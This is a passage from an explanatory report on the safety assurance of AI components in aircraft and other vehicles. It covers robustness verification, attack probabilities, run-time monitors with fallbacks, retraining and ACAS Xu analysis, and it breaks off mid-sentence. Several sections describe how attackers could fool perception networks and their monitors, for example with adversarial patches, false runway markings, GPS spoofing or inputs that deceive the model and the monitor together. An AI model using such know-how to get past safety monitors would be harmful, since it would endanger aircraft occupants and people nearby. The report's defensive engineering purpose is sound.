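$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}_f(x)\big], \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}_f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The symbol **1**<sub>f</sub> is again 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, and 𝔼<sub>x</sub> is the average over natural images *x*. In the second expression, an image counts as a failure if even one permitted change makes the network wrong.

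Testers can look for that change by attacking the network, which is much more efficient than random sampling. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable. Failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that none exists, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, and a cleverer attacker may find one later.

Pai suggests including robustness in the calculation by dividing the permitted miss rate into one part for abnormal inputs and another for ordinary errors. The first part would depend on how often abnormal inputs that cause failures occur. Developers can measure that frequency for dirt on the lens using data from aircraft in service. The frequency of attacks is the hardest to estimate because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, and the proposal leaves it undetermined.

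### Proving that no permitted change can work

A verifier is a program that calculates the range of outputs a network can produce when its input varies within a given range. It tries to prove that no harmful change exists, rather than searching for one.

A toy network with two pixels shows the idea. Let the pixels have brightness *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, and let the network calculate

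$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad s = h_2 - 2h_1$$

The network reports a sign if the score *s* is positive. For this image, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.6 and the score is 0.4. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.07, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.24 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at least 0.46, so the score is at least 0.46 − 0.48 = −0.02. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the attacker can make the network miss the sign.

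The bound is too pessimistic, however, because it combines the largest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which requires the first pixel to be bright, with the smallest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which requires the same pixel to be dark. The verifier can treat values of *x*<sub>1</sub> below and above 0.6 separately, which gives lower bounds on the score of 0.12 and 0.05. Both are positive, which proves that no change of up to 0.07 can hide the sign. The largest change for which a verifier finds such a proof is a certified robustness bound for that image.

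Each further split can double the number of cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* proves that for some networks, any verifier that always reaches an answer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of units like *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. Verifiers that stop early are faster, but they sometimes answer "unknown" about a network that is robust.

An annual competition gives an idea of the size of network that these tools are tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that range from small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A typical problem consists of one network, one image, a permitted size of change and a time limit. The closest to the braking system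 is a set of 45 traffic-sign problems, which use networks of up to 1.7 million parameters. The tools have six hours for the whole set, an average of eight minutes per problem. The largest classifier appears in only 18 problems. A problem's inclusion in the competition does not mean that a proof exists, because a tool may run out of time.

A proof of this kind covers a limited set of attacks. If it assumes that no pixel changes by more than a small amount, it rules out attacks that add faint noise to the whole image, but not a poster, which changes a few pixels a great deal. It also does not cover the next image, in which the sign is slightly larger. Verifiers could cover such changes by varying the distance instead of the pixels, as one set of problems in the competition allows. It includes a network that generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the distance.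 A similar proof for the sign detector could cover every distance from 85 to 66 metres, but only for scenes that the generator can produce.

Developers can also combine proofs with random tests by drawing a random sample of natural images, trying to prove robustness for each one, and counting every image without a proof as a miss. Hoeffding's inequality applies to that count because the images are sampled randomly and each proof covers every change the attacker is permitted to make. It gives an upper bound on *R*<sub>worst</sub> for those changes. The bound still describes an average over natural images, so an attacker who can choose the time and place may find an approach on which most images lack a proof.

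### From the proof to the aircraft

A verifier usually reasons about exact numbers, while the computer in the vehicle rounds them. Very near the boundary between two answers, rounding can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for 2026 because of this. Under the old rules, one tool's proof that a network was safe and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct if the counterexample broke the requirement only within the permitted rounding error. Under the new rules, such a counterexample can't refute a proof, but the organisers accept that some borderline results will still depend on the details of the computer.

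Verifiers are software too and can have faults. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. One tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples because of a late programming error. The team behind vibecheck, which came second, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Its score is impressive, but developers who want to use a proof in a safety assessment need evidence that the verifier is sound.

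Other applications are much easier to verify than camera-based ones. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 parameters. The network has separate requirements for average accuracy, rounding errors and robustness. Developers check average accuracy on a test set. The robustness requirement is that the network's internal and final results stay within their own ranges for any parameter values within the specified ranges. That would prevent an absurd weight estimate, but the network could still give a plausible weight that is wrong.

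If the inputs are few enough, developers can avoid both sampling and proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes dividing the input space into a grid and checking the network at every point. The paper calls the result a deterministic bound, stronger than any from statistical learning theory. The bound depends on a meaningful grid, and unless the vehicle rounds its inputs to the grid, developers must separately justify the network's behaviour between the points. Five inputs with 100 values each give ten billion points, which a computer can check. A greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels, the format that the small research drone uses, has about 10<sup>36,990</sup> possible values, too many for any computer to check. A camera system therefore has to rely on samples, proofs about small regions and protection provided by the rest of the vehicle.

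### Does an attack have a probability?

The table above gives the share of attacked operations that the braking system could tolerate. People disagree about whether the actual share can be estimated, and the fullest argument about this comes from research on terrorism.

In Rios and Rios Insua's summary of the debate, Ezell and colleagues defend ordinary probabilistic methods such as event trees. An event tree follows an attack forward from its first step and assigns a probability to each event that could follow. Supporters of this approach regard a probability as a statement of current knowledge. They see "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of a natural hazard or an engineering failure, a view that Brown and Cox quote in order to reject it. A practical argument also supports including attacks, since leaving them out of a fault tree in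 effect gives them a probability of zero.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that such estimates are unjustified in general, because attackers gather information and compare their options before they act. In a second article in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, Brown and Cox argue that an estimate is less accurate than a random guess if the attacker uses it to decide where to strike. For example, an airport might rank its signs by the likelihood of an attack and put guards at the first ten. An attacker who sees the guards will choose the eleventh, and the ranking will be wrong because the airport acted on it.

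The objection applies most strongly to an attacker who studies the system. It applies less to vandals who cover signs without knowing that a braking system exists, because an airport can count such incidents and expect a similar number next year. Their frequency belongs in the fault tree alongside the frequencies of glare and dirt.

When an attacker can adapt, some analysts replace the probability of an attack with a sequence of decisions. The defender chooses protections, the attacker observes them and picks an attack, and the defender responds. In Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, the researcher Parnell says that treating such decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. But analysts who model the decisions still have to make assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. If they always assume the worst,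 they may spend the whole budget on an attack that nobody would attempt.

Aviation covers deliberate acts in separate security documents. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* calls for a separate security risk assessment of deliberate electronic interference that could make an aircraft unsafe. *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, which covers smaller aeroplanes, requires developers to address threats that can cause hazardous or catastrophic failures.

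The braking system fits badly into this arrangement. Its failures are only minor, so this last requirement would not apply to them. A sheet over a sign or a printed pattern can change what the aircraft does, but neither is an electronic interaction in any ordinary sense. The security team may therefore consider the poster outside its task, while the safety team leaves it out because somebody put it there on purpose.

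Developers can make progress without settling the dispute if they divide the risk into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{failure from attack}) = \Pr(\text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The second factor is the probability of a failure once somebody attacks, and developers can investigate it with adversarial tests and proofs. Only the first factor depends on the attacker's decisions. A cautious regulator could set the first factor to 1 and require the component to meet its target during an attack. In the binomial formula, the network's miss rate would have to stay below 0.124 even with a hostile pattern in view. Few developers could guarantee that for a camera network, given how many published defences have failed. A less cautious regulator could accept the limit of 1 attacked operation in 2,600 and ask the developer to explain why attacks should be rarer than that. The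 developer might point to the airport's fences and patrols, and the regulator can check whether they exist.

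## Limiting what a wrong AI output can do

Developers can also design the vehicle so that a wrong output from the AI component does little harm. In a common design, called run-time assurance, a simpler system checks the AI component's commands while the vehicle operates and lets the component steer only if they are acceptable.

### Propose, check, hand over

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269) describes this design for aircraft, mainly drones. ASTM approved the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active. The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning a part that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices, and so covers most trained models.

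The design works in five steps:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data and rejects or marks invalid values.
2. The AI component proposes a command.
3. A run-time monitor compares the command, the vehicle's behaviour or both with a threshold.
4. If they cross the threshold, a switch disconnects the AI component and connects a fallback controller.
5. The fallback controller keeps the vehicle within its safe limits. The monitor may return control to the AI component once its output is acceptable again.

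The fallback controller has to keep the vehicle safe, but it doesn't have to do the AI component's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, the classic control design behind the pattern. US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind, which protects human pilots but cannot fly a mission. It leaves the pilot in control until a crash into the ground is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

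The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the AI component could not. This design helps only if they are easier to verify than the model, and Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asked whether designers can build them that way. They can for a rule such as "stay inside this area", because a short program can check a position against a map, but a monitor for "do not land on a person" has to recognise people, which is the hard part of the AI component's own task.

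The threshold must lie inside the safe limit, because noticing a problem and recovering from it both take time. If the vehicle approaches the limit at speed *v*, a cautious margin is

$$\text{margin} \ge v \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}})$$

Suppose a taxiing aircraft drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The monitor takes 0.6 seconds to notice, switching controllers takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 3 seconds to stop the aircraft. The aircraft could drift 1.85 metres in those 3.7 seconds, so the monitor's threshold has to be at least that far inside the edge of the taxiway. A wider margin is safer but causes more false alarms. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

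The protection also has its own operating domain, which ASTM defines as the conditions in which a monitor and a fallback both work. If the monitor needs good GPS reception and the fallback needs a dry surface, the aircraft has no protection on a wet taxiway, even when reception is good.

### What a monitor can check

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate how many metres an aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off that line. A controller uses both estimates to steer.

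The simplest check limits the output range. If TaxiNet's output places the aircraft 40 metres from the centre line of a taxiway 20 metres wide, either the output is wrong or the aircraft has left the taxiway, and in both cases the aircraft should stop. The monitor can also check whether the change between successive outputs is physically possible. A sideways jump of 3 metres between two images a thirtieth of a second apart would require a speed of 90 metres per second. Neither check catches an error that grows slowly and stays within the plausible range.

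Other monitors check the input for images unlike those in the training data. They can catch fog or an unfamiliar airport before the model gives a bad answer. But models sometimes handle unfamiliar images correctly and make errors on familiar ones. Detectors tested against fixed attacks also often do worse against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Comparing sensors gives more independent evidence. If the camera puts the aircraft 1 metre left of the centre line and GPS puts it 6 metres left, something is wrong, but these two readings alone don't show which sensor is right. In a related check called RAIM, a GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs tests whether their signals agree on one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this check to a camera. Its network locates several visual features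 and estimates its uncertainty about each, so a monitor can test whether they all fit a single aircraft position. A false runway could still pass this test if its features were consistent with each other.

Designers can also let several models vote. If three models each fail on 1 image in 1,000 and their errors are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 images in a million:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6} \quad \text{for } p = 10^{-3}$$

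Models trained on similar data, however, tend to fail on the same images. If all three share 1 percent of their errors, those shared errors alone occur on 10 images in a million. Using different training data and kinds of sensor reduces the overlap more reliably than changing the network structure and training on the same images.

### How much a monitor gains

A vehicle with a monitor can still become unsafe in two ways. The monitor can miss a wrong output, or the vehicle can hand over to a fallback that fails:

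$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \Pr(\text{wrong})\,\Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong}) + \Pr(\text{handover})\,\Pr(\text{fallback fails} \mid \text{handover})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI component gives a dangerously wrong output on 1 flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. The first term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Even a monitor with a fairly high miss rate cuts the risk from wrong outputs by a factor of 100.

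The second term includes false alarms, because every false alarm also causes a handover. If the vehicle hands over on 2 flights in 1,000 and the fallback fails once in 1,000 handovers, the term adds 2 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the designers make the monitor more sensitive, it might miss only 1 error in 1,000 but cause a handover on 1 flight in 20. The first term would then fall to 10⁻⁶, but the second would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵, making the vehicle about four times as likely to become unsafe.

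Designers also need failures to test the monitor on. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) sets alarm levels from recorded failures. The number of failures must exceed 1/*δ* − 1, where *δ* is the permitted miss rate. A miss rate of 1 in 100 therefore requires at least 100 recorded failures, and with fewer the monitor has to raise the alarm all the time. These failures are harder to collect when the model is accurate.

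The factor of 100 also depends on the monitor and the AI component failing for different reasons. A common cause is one event that defeats several supposedly independent protections at once. The table shows how quickly common causes remove the benefit.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong output | Chance that the monitor misses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 percent of wrong outputs also deceive the monitor | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
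| 5 percent also deceive it | 10⁻³ | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All of them also deceive it | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| An attacker deceives both on this flight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the monitor has no effect. This would happen if a route planner and its monitor took the vehicle's position from the same GPS receiver, and every wrong route came from a false position. In the last row, an attacker sends a false GPS signal, so the low natural error rate no longer helps either.

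### TaxiNet with monitors

Cofer, from Collins Aerospace, built run-time assurance around the neural network TaxiNet in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The system was meant to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. Three monitors estimated the distance from the centre line without using the network. One added up GPS velocity over time, another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third added up acceleration from inertial sensors. The system continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence and could command the aircraft to proceed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. A separate monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, which could allow the aircraft to resume after an intervention.

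To provoke failures, the team trained one version of TaxiNet only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation doesn't report the number of runs or any error rates, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

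The three monitors are also not fully independent, even though they use different sensors. In Cofer's design, the line detector's estimate can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If old paint on the taxiway misleads both TaxiNet and the line detector, the resulting error could therefore spread to all three monitors.

In later simulations, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searched for starting positions and headings from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. Many were near the runway's edges, and runway markings sometimes misled the network. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) added an anomaly detector and a fallback that slows the aircraft, which in one test case reduced the share of states that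 led to failure from 25.75 to 18.24 percent. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reduced it to 14.83 percent with a failure detector and fallback, although the extra computation slowed the system from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

These percentages are shares of possible states, and an aircraft does not enter all states equally often. It normally stays near the centre line, away from many of the failures, so the risk per taxi operation could be much lower than 14.83 percent. Designers cannot use that figure in the formula above without knowing how often the aircraft enters each state. The comparison still shows that a fallback needs enough room to work, because slowing down may come too late if the aircraft is already at the edge and pointing outwards.

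### Flight tests with a modified F-16

The most detailed recent flight results come from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, but the backup's share grows as the aircraft approaches one and can reach 100 percent.

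To decide how much to intervene, the system predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

Here *x* is the aircraft's current state, and *φ*<sub>b</sub>(*θ*, *x*) is its predicted state after *θ* seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function *h* is negative if the aircraft breaks a limit. The function *h*<sub>b</sub> is at least zero if the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain, such as level flight, by the end of the prediction time *T*. As long as *h<sub>I</sub>* is not negative, the backup manoeuvre can still recover the aircraft safely. For example, if the lowest permitted altitude is 500 metres and pulling out of the current dive uses 300 metres of height, the manoeuvre must begin at or above 800 metres.

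The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and the permitted area. The system kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. A person supplied the commands, so the flights did not test an AI pilot. The result should still partly apply to AI pilots, because the method can treat a bad command the same way whether it comes from a person or a network. But the pilots tried to break the limits only through the controls, not by falsifying sensor data. With a false altitude reading, the system would calculate the wrong moment to pull up.

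The same aircraft flew with an outside developer's autonomous agent in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports tests of improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, but gives no results. NASA has also flown an aircraft on which run-time-assured functions detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres in response (Ancel, 2024).

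### When the fallback is unsafe

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, though stopping on a runway in use creates another hazard. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land without the function that has just failed. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and it needs a position estimate to hover accurately.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a simulated drone that uses vision to land. If its vision fails while it is flying its preferred route, the remaining measurement may not be enough to keep it within its boundaries. The drone can avoid this by planning its fallback in advance and rejecting any route from which the fallback would not work. This reduces performance somewhat on every flight, even when nothing goes wrong.

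Drones in underground mines have even fewer options, because GPS does not work there. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. On the way back it could still hit a wall or, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. The drone's safety assessment therefore includes a dependent failure analysis, which looks for links between failures that designers might otherwise treat as separate. For any vehicle that returns home by satellite navigation, this analysis should include spoofing, because the false position that triggered the handover may also send the vehicle the wrong way.

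A ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, and it may also lose the ability to steer. At one knot (0.5 metres per second), it drifts about 900 metres in half an hour, which may be harmless in the open ocean but can put it aground in a narrow channel. A satellite that shuts down its pointing control may turn its solar panels away from the Sun and its antenna away from the Earth, so satellites have a safe mode ("Satellites: image screening, pointing and control in orbit").

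### How long a person needs

ASTM allows a person to act as the fallback, but it also requires the fallback's output to be available at the moment it is selected. A pilot with both hands on the controls may come close to meeting this requirement, but someone who is watching another vehicle or has lost the radio link to an attacker's jamming does not meet it.

The 3 seconds that Pai allows in the braking example apply to a pilot on board who is already looking for signs. A remote operator has to receive the alarm, notice it, work out what the vehicle is doing and send a command, and the vehicle then has to respond. The operator can prevent the accident only if all these steps are finished before it would happen.

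Suppose a shore operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 40 seconds to understand the traffic and 10 seconds to send a command. A ship at 12 knots travels about 370 metres before it starts to turn. A minute would be far too long for a drone about to hit a crane. A satellite may wait hours until it passes over a ground station. These times are assumptions, and designers should measure the real ones in exercises with unexpected alarms, because operators who expect an alarm will react faster.

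An automatic fallback can make a vehicle easier to manage before a person takes over. For example, slowing a ship from 12 knots to 6 doubles the time it takes to cover the same distance, which helps as long as the ship can still steer at that speed ("Ships: detecting other vessels, false position data and the new international code" covers the duties of remote operators).

### After the model changes

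Developers retrain models to correct errors or to cover new conditions. For example, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports using simulated runway scenes to find faults in Boeing's centre-line network and then retraining it. Retraining can change the model's output for any image, including those the old model handled correctly.

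Run-time assurance should make updates easier. ASTM revised its standard partly so that developers could upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The argument is that the monitor and fallback still enforce the same limits after the upgrade. This argument is stronger for monitors that measure the vehicle's own state, such as its distance from the taxiway's edge, than for monitors that look for errors in the model's output, because a new model makes different errors.

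A more accurate model can make the vehicle less safe. Suppose that retraining halves the error rate in the earlier example from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, mostly by removing obvious mistakes that the monitor used to catch. The remaining errors are harder to spot, so the monitor now misses 1 in 20 of them instead of 1 in 100. The chance of an undetected error is now 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 times as high as before.

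| Earlier evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Error rate in tests | Repeat with images that the developers did not use for training or for choosing between versions |
| Adversarial tests and robustness proofs | Repeat, because they apply to the old weights |
| Records of where data came from | Extend to all new data and pre-trained parts |
| The monitor's miss and false alarm rates | Measure again with the new model's errors |
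| Speed and rounding errors | Measure again on the vehicle's own computer |
| Tests of the fallback | Keep, unless the new model can bring about a handover at a higher speed or closer to a hazard |
| Hazards and unsafe commands | Review if the model's task, outputs or operating domain have changed |

A safety case records why the vehicle is acceptably safe and what that judgement depends on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it leaves the taxiway less often than its safety target permits. The argument would be that the AI component rarely gives a dangerous output, the monitor catches most of those that occur, the fallback stops the aircraft in time, and no likely common cause makes all three fail. The evidence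 for each part would come from test results, proofs and the common-cause analysis.

These links show which claims an update affects. If developers retrain a model without repeating the adversarial tests, they no longer have evidence for the claim that it resists attacks, even if its ordinary accuracy has improved. They then have to repeat the tests, restrict the operating domain or keep the old model in service.

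The evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same, for instance when an airport repaints its markings. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) therefore proposes a dynamic assurance case, which combines the written argument with measures of confidence that the system calculates during operation. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) applies such measures to an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If measured confidence falls, developers could investigate or restrict the system. They would still need an independent check of the aircraft's position, because measured confidence may stay high when misleading input causes the component to make an error.

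*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical regulatory guidance for the operational phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. Lee and colleagues add that outside suppliers may change a model without notice, so the approved configuration no longer exists. A vehicle's safety case should therefore identify the exact weights, software, processor and monitor thresholds it covers, and the vehicle should block any other combination from running until someone has assessed it.

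## Aircraft: collision avoidance, camera-based landing and certification

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists camera-based landing, spotting other aircraft and checking a delivery pad for obstacles among the uses of AI in aviation. Researchers have closely studied AI that chooses a turn to avoid another aircraft and AI that finds the runway in a camera image.

| | Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu networks) | Camera-based landing |
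|---|---|---|
| Input | Seven quantities, including the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed | Images of the ground ahead |
| Output | "Clear of conflict" or one of four turns | Whether a runway is in view, and where its corners are |
| Authority | Advises a remote pilot or commands the autopilot | Guides a pilot or commands the autopilot |
| Ways to deceive it | False position data, or an aircraft that flies into a situation the networks handle badly | False markings or lights, an adversarial patch, poisoned training images |
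| Effect | A turn towards the other aircraft, no turn or a needless one | A landing beside the runway, or an abandoned approach |
| Fallback | The original tables, a simpler avoidance rule or the remote pilot | Another landing aid, or a climb and a second attempt |

### Compressing the collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, one of a family of systems that the FAA sponsored. Its designers assigned a very high penalty to a collision and a much lower one to an unnecessary turn, then calculated the expected penalty for every advisory in every situation and stored the results in a table. During flight, a program looks up the current situation about once a second and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The advisory can be "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

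The costs depend on the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. These seven quantities have so many combinations that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers had thinned it out, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the costs.

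The best-known version consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 units. Each stores 13,305 numbers, for a total of about 600,000. At four bytes per number, the networks take up 2.4 megabytes, less than 1/800 the size of the table.

However, the networks only approximate the table. If a left turn has a cost of 10.1 and a right turn 10.3, an error of 0.3 in either cost can reverse the choice. Julian and colleagues trained their network to penalize errors more heavily when they were likely to change the best advisory, which makes reversals rarer but does not rule them out.

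### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built the verifier Reluplex and tested it mainly on these networks. Each unit calculates the larger of zero and a weighted sum, as in the two-pixel network in "From a safety target to a required error rate". Splitting every unit into its two cases would produce 2<sup>300</sup> combinations per network. Reluplex avoids most of them. It starts with the linear equations and temporarily allows violations of the rule that connects a unit's input to its output. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if repairs keep failing.

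Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" (lower is better) stays below a set limit when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved, for all 42 networks tested, that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and flying towards the drone. For another property, it found an input for which one network gave an advisory that the property ruled out.

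Proving the head-on property does not prove that the drone avoids a collision. The property covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead (about 460 to 550 metres), with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft therefore approach each other at 1,940 feet (590 metres) per second or faster and meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn moves the drone about 7 metres sideways. Analysts usually count anything closer than 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally, with little vertical separation, as a near collision. The drone would have to turn for more than four seconds to get that far from the intruder's path.

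The property is still worth proving, because a network that advised no turn in this situation would clearly be faulty. But to avoid the intruder, the drone must start turning several seconds earlier, at distances the proof does not cover.

### Collisions in the closed loop

A collision-avoidance network can lead an aircraft into a collision even if the advice it gives in each situation is acceptable. Suppose it advises a turn whenever an intruder approaches head-on, but alternates between left and right every second. After twenty seconds, the aircraft is back on its original heading and still in the intruder's path. To find such failures, analysts have to study the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which in turn changes the network's next input.

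In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to check whether the networks could allow them. They first rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that every situation within a grid cell produced the same advisory. Starting from the states in which the aircraft were too close, they calculated which states could have come one step earlier, and kept those in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until either no earlier states were left, which meant the collision could not happen, or the chain reached the start of an encounter, which meant it might be possible. In the second case, they made the grid finer until they could either rule out the collision or reproduce it with the original, unrounded networks.

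They reproduced collisions with the original networks under assumptions that all favoured the system. The drone had perfect sensor data, followed each advisory instantly and turned ideally, while the intruder flew in a straight line. Noisy sensors or a slow autopilot therefore cannot explain the collisions.

A counterexample proves that a collision is possible but not how often it would happen, so it gives no rate to compare with a safety target. The analysis covers networks trained on an early prototype of the tables, and it does not establish whether the tables themselves would have avoided the same collisions. It does show that Reluplex's earlier proofs about these networks, though correct, did not guarantee that an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid a collision.

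Developers could reduce the risk from compression by keeping the original table entries wherever the networks choose a different advisory. If the advisories differed in 1 percent of a 2-gigabyte table, the exceptions would take about 20 megabytes. The grid check that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes suits such a system because each network has only five inputs. With the exceptions, the system would match the table at every grid point, but developers would still need a closed-loop analysis of the table and of the behaviour between grid points.

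These networks take in numbers rather than images, so an attacker can deceive them without a printed pattern. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that false radio signals could make TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, detect nonexistent aircraft and issue unwanted advisories. Similar signals could mislead ACAS Xu whether it used networks or tables, so the remedy is to check position data against another source, such as radar.

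A hostile aircraft could also exploit the networks without sending any false signal. The intruders in Bak and Tran's analysis only fly straight, so the attacker would not need to manoeuvre but would have to begin the encounter in the right place. Comparing sensors would not help, because their readings would all be accurate.

### Finding the runway with a camera

Airliners often land by following radio beams from antennas beside the runway. Many small airfields don't have these antennas, and jamming or spoofing can disrupt satellite navigation. A camera on the aircraft can help guide a landing without radio beams or satellite signals.

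EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera-based landing system in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). The system's neural network estimates whether an image contains a runway and, if so, where its four corners are. Conventional software then tracks the corners from one image to the next. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V, with design steps going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. The study added steps for preparing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned, which turns the V into a W. A second study in 2021 covered topics the first had left open, such as running the network on an aircraft's computer, and its main example was a system that detects other aircraft.

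The danger of an error depends on whether it shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. Suppose the network places the whole runway 0.2 degrees too far to the left. This is an error of 7 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres but only 0.7 metres at 200 metres, so the aircraft can correct its course during the approach. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway 150 metres away for the runway, the error is still 150 metres at touchdown. Pilots also make this mistake. In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and climbed away just in time to avoid a collision.

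An attacker would therefore gain most from a false runway that stays in one place, or from a pattern that moves all four corners together. The consistency check described in "Limiting what a wrong AI output can do" might miss both. Comparing the result with a map and an independent position source would be more likely to reveal a shift of 150 metres.

Researchers have adapted robustness proofs to runway detection. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *VerifIoU*, calculate how far a small change to the image can reduce the overlap between the box that a network draws and the correct one. The usual measure is the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For example, if the correct box is 100 by 40 pixels and a proof limits the error of each edge to 3 pixels, the worst case is a box of 94 by 34, and the overlap is

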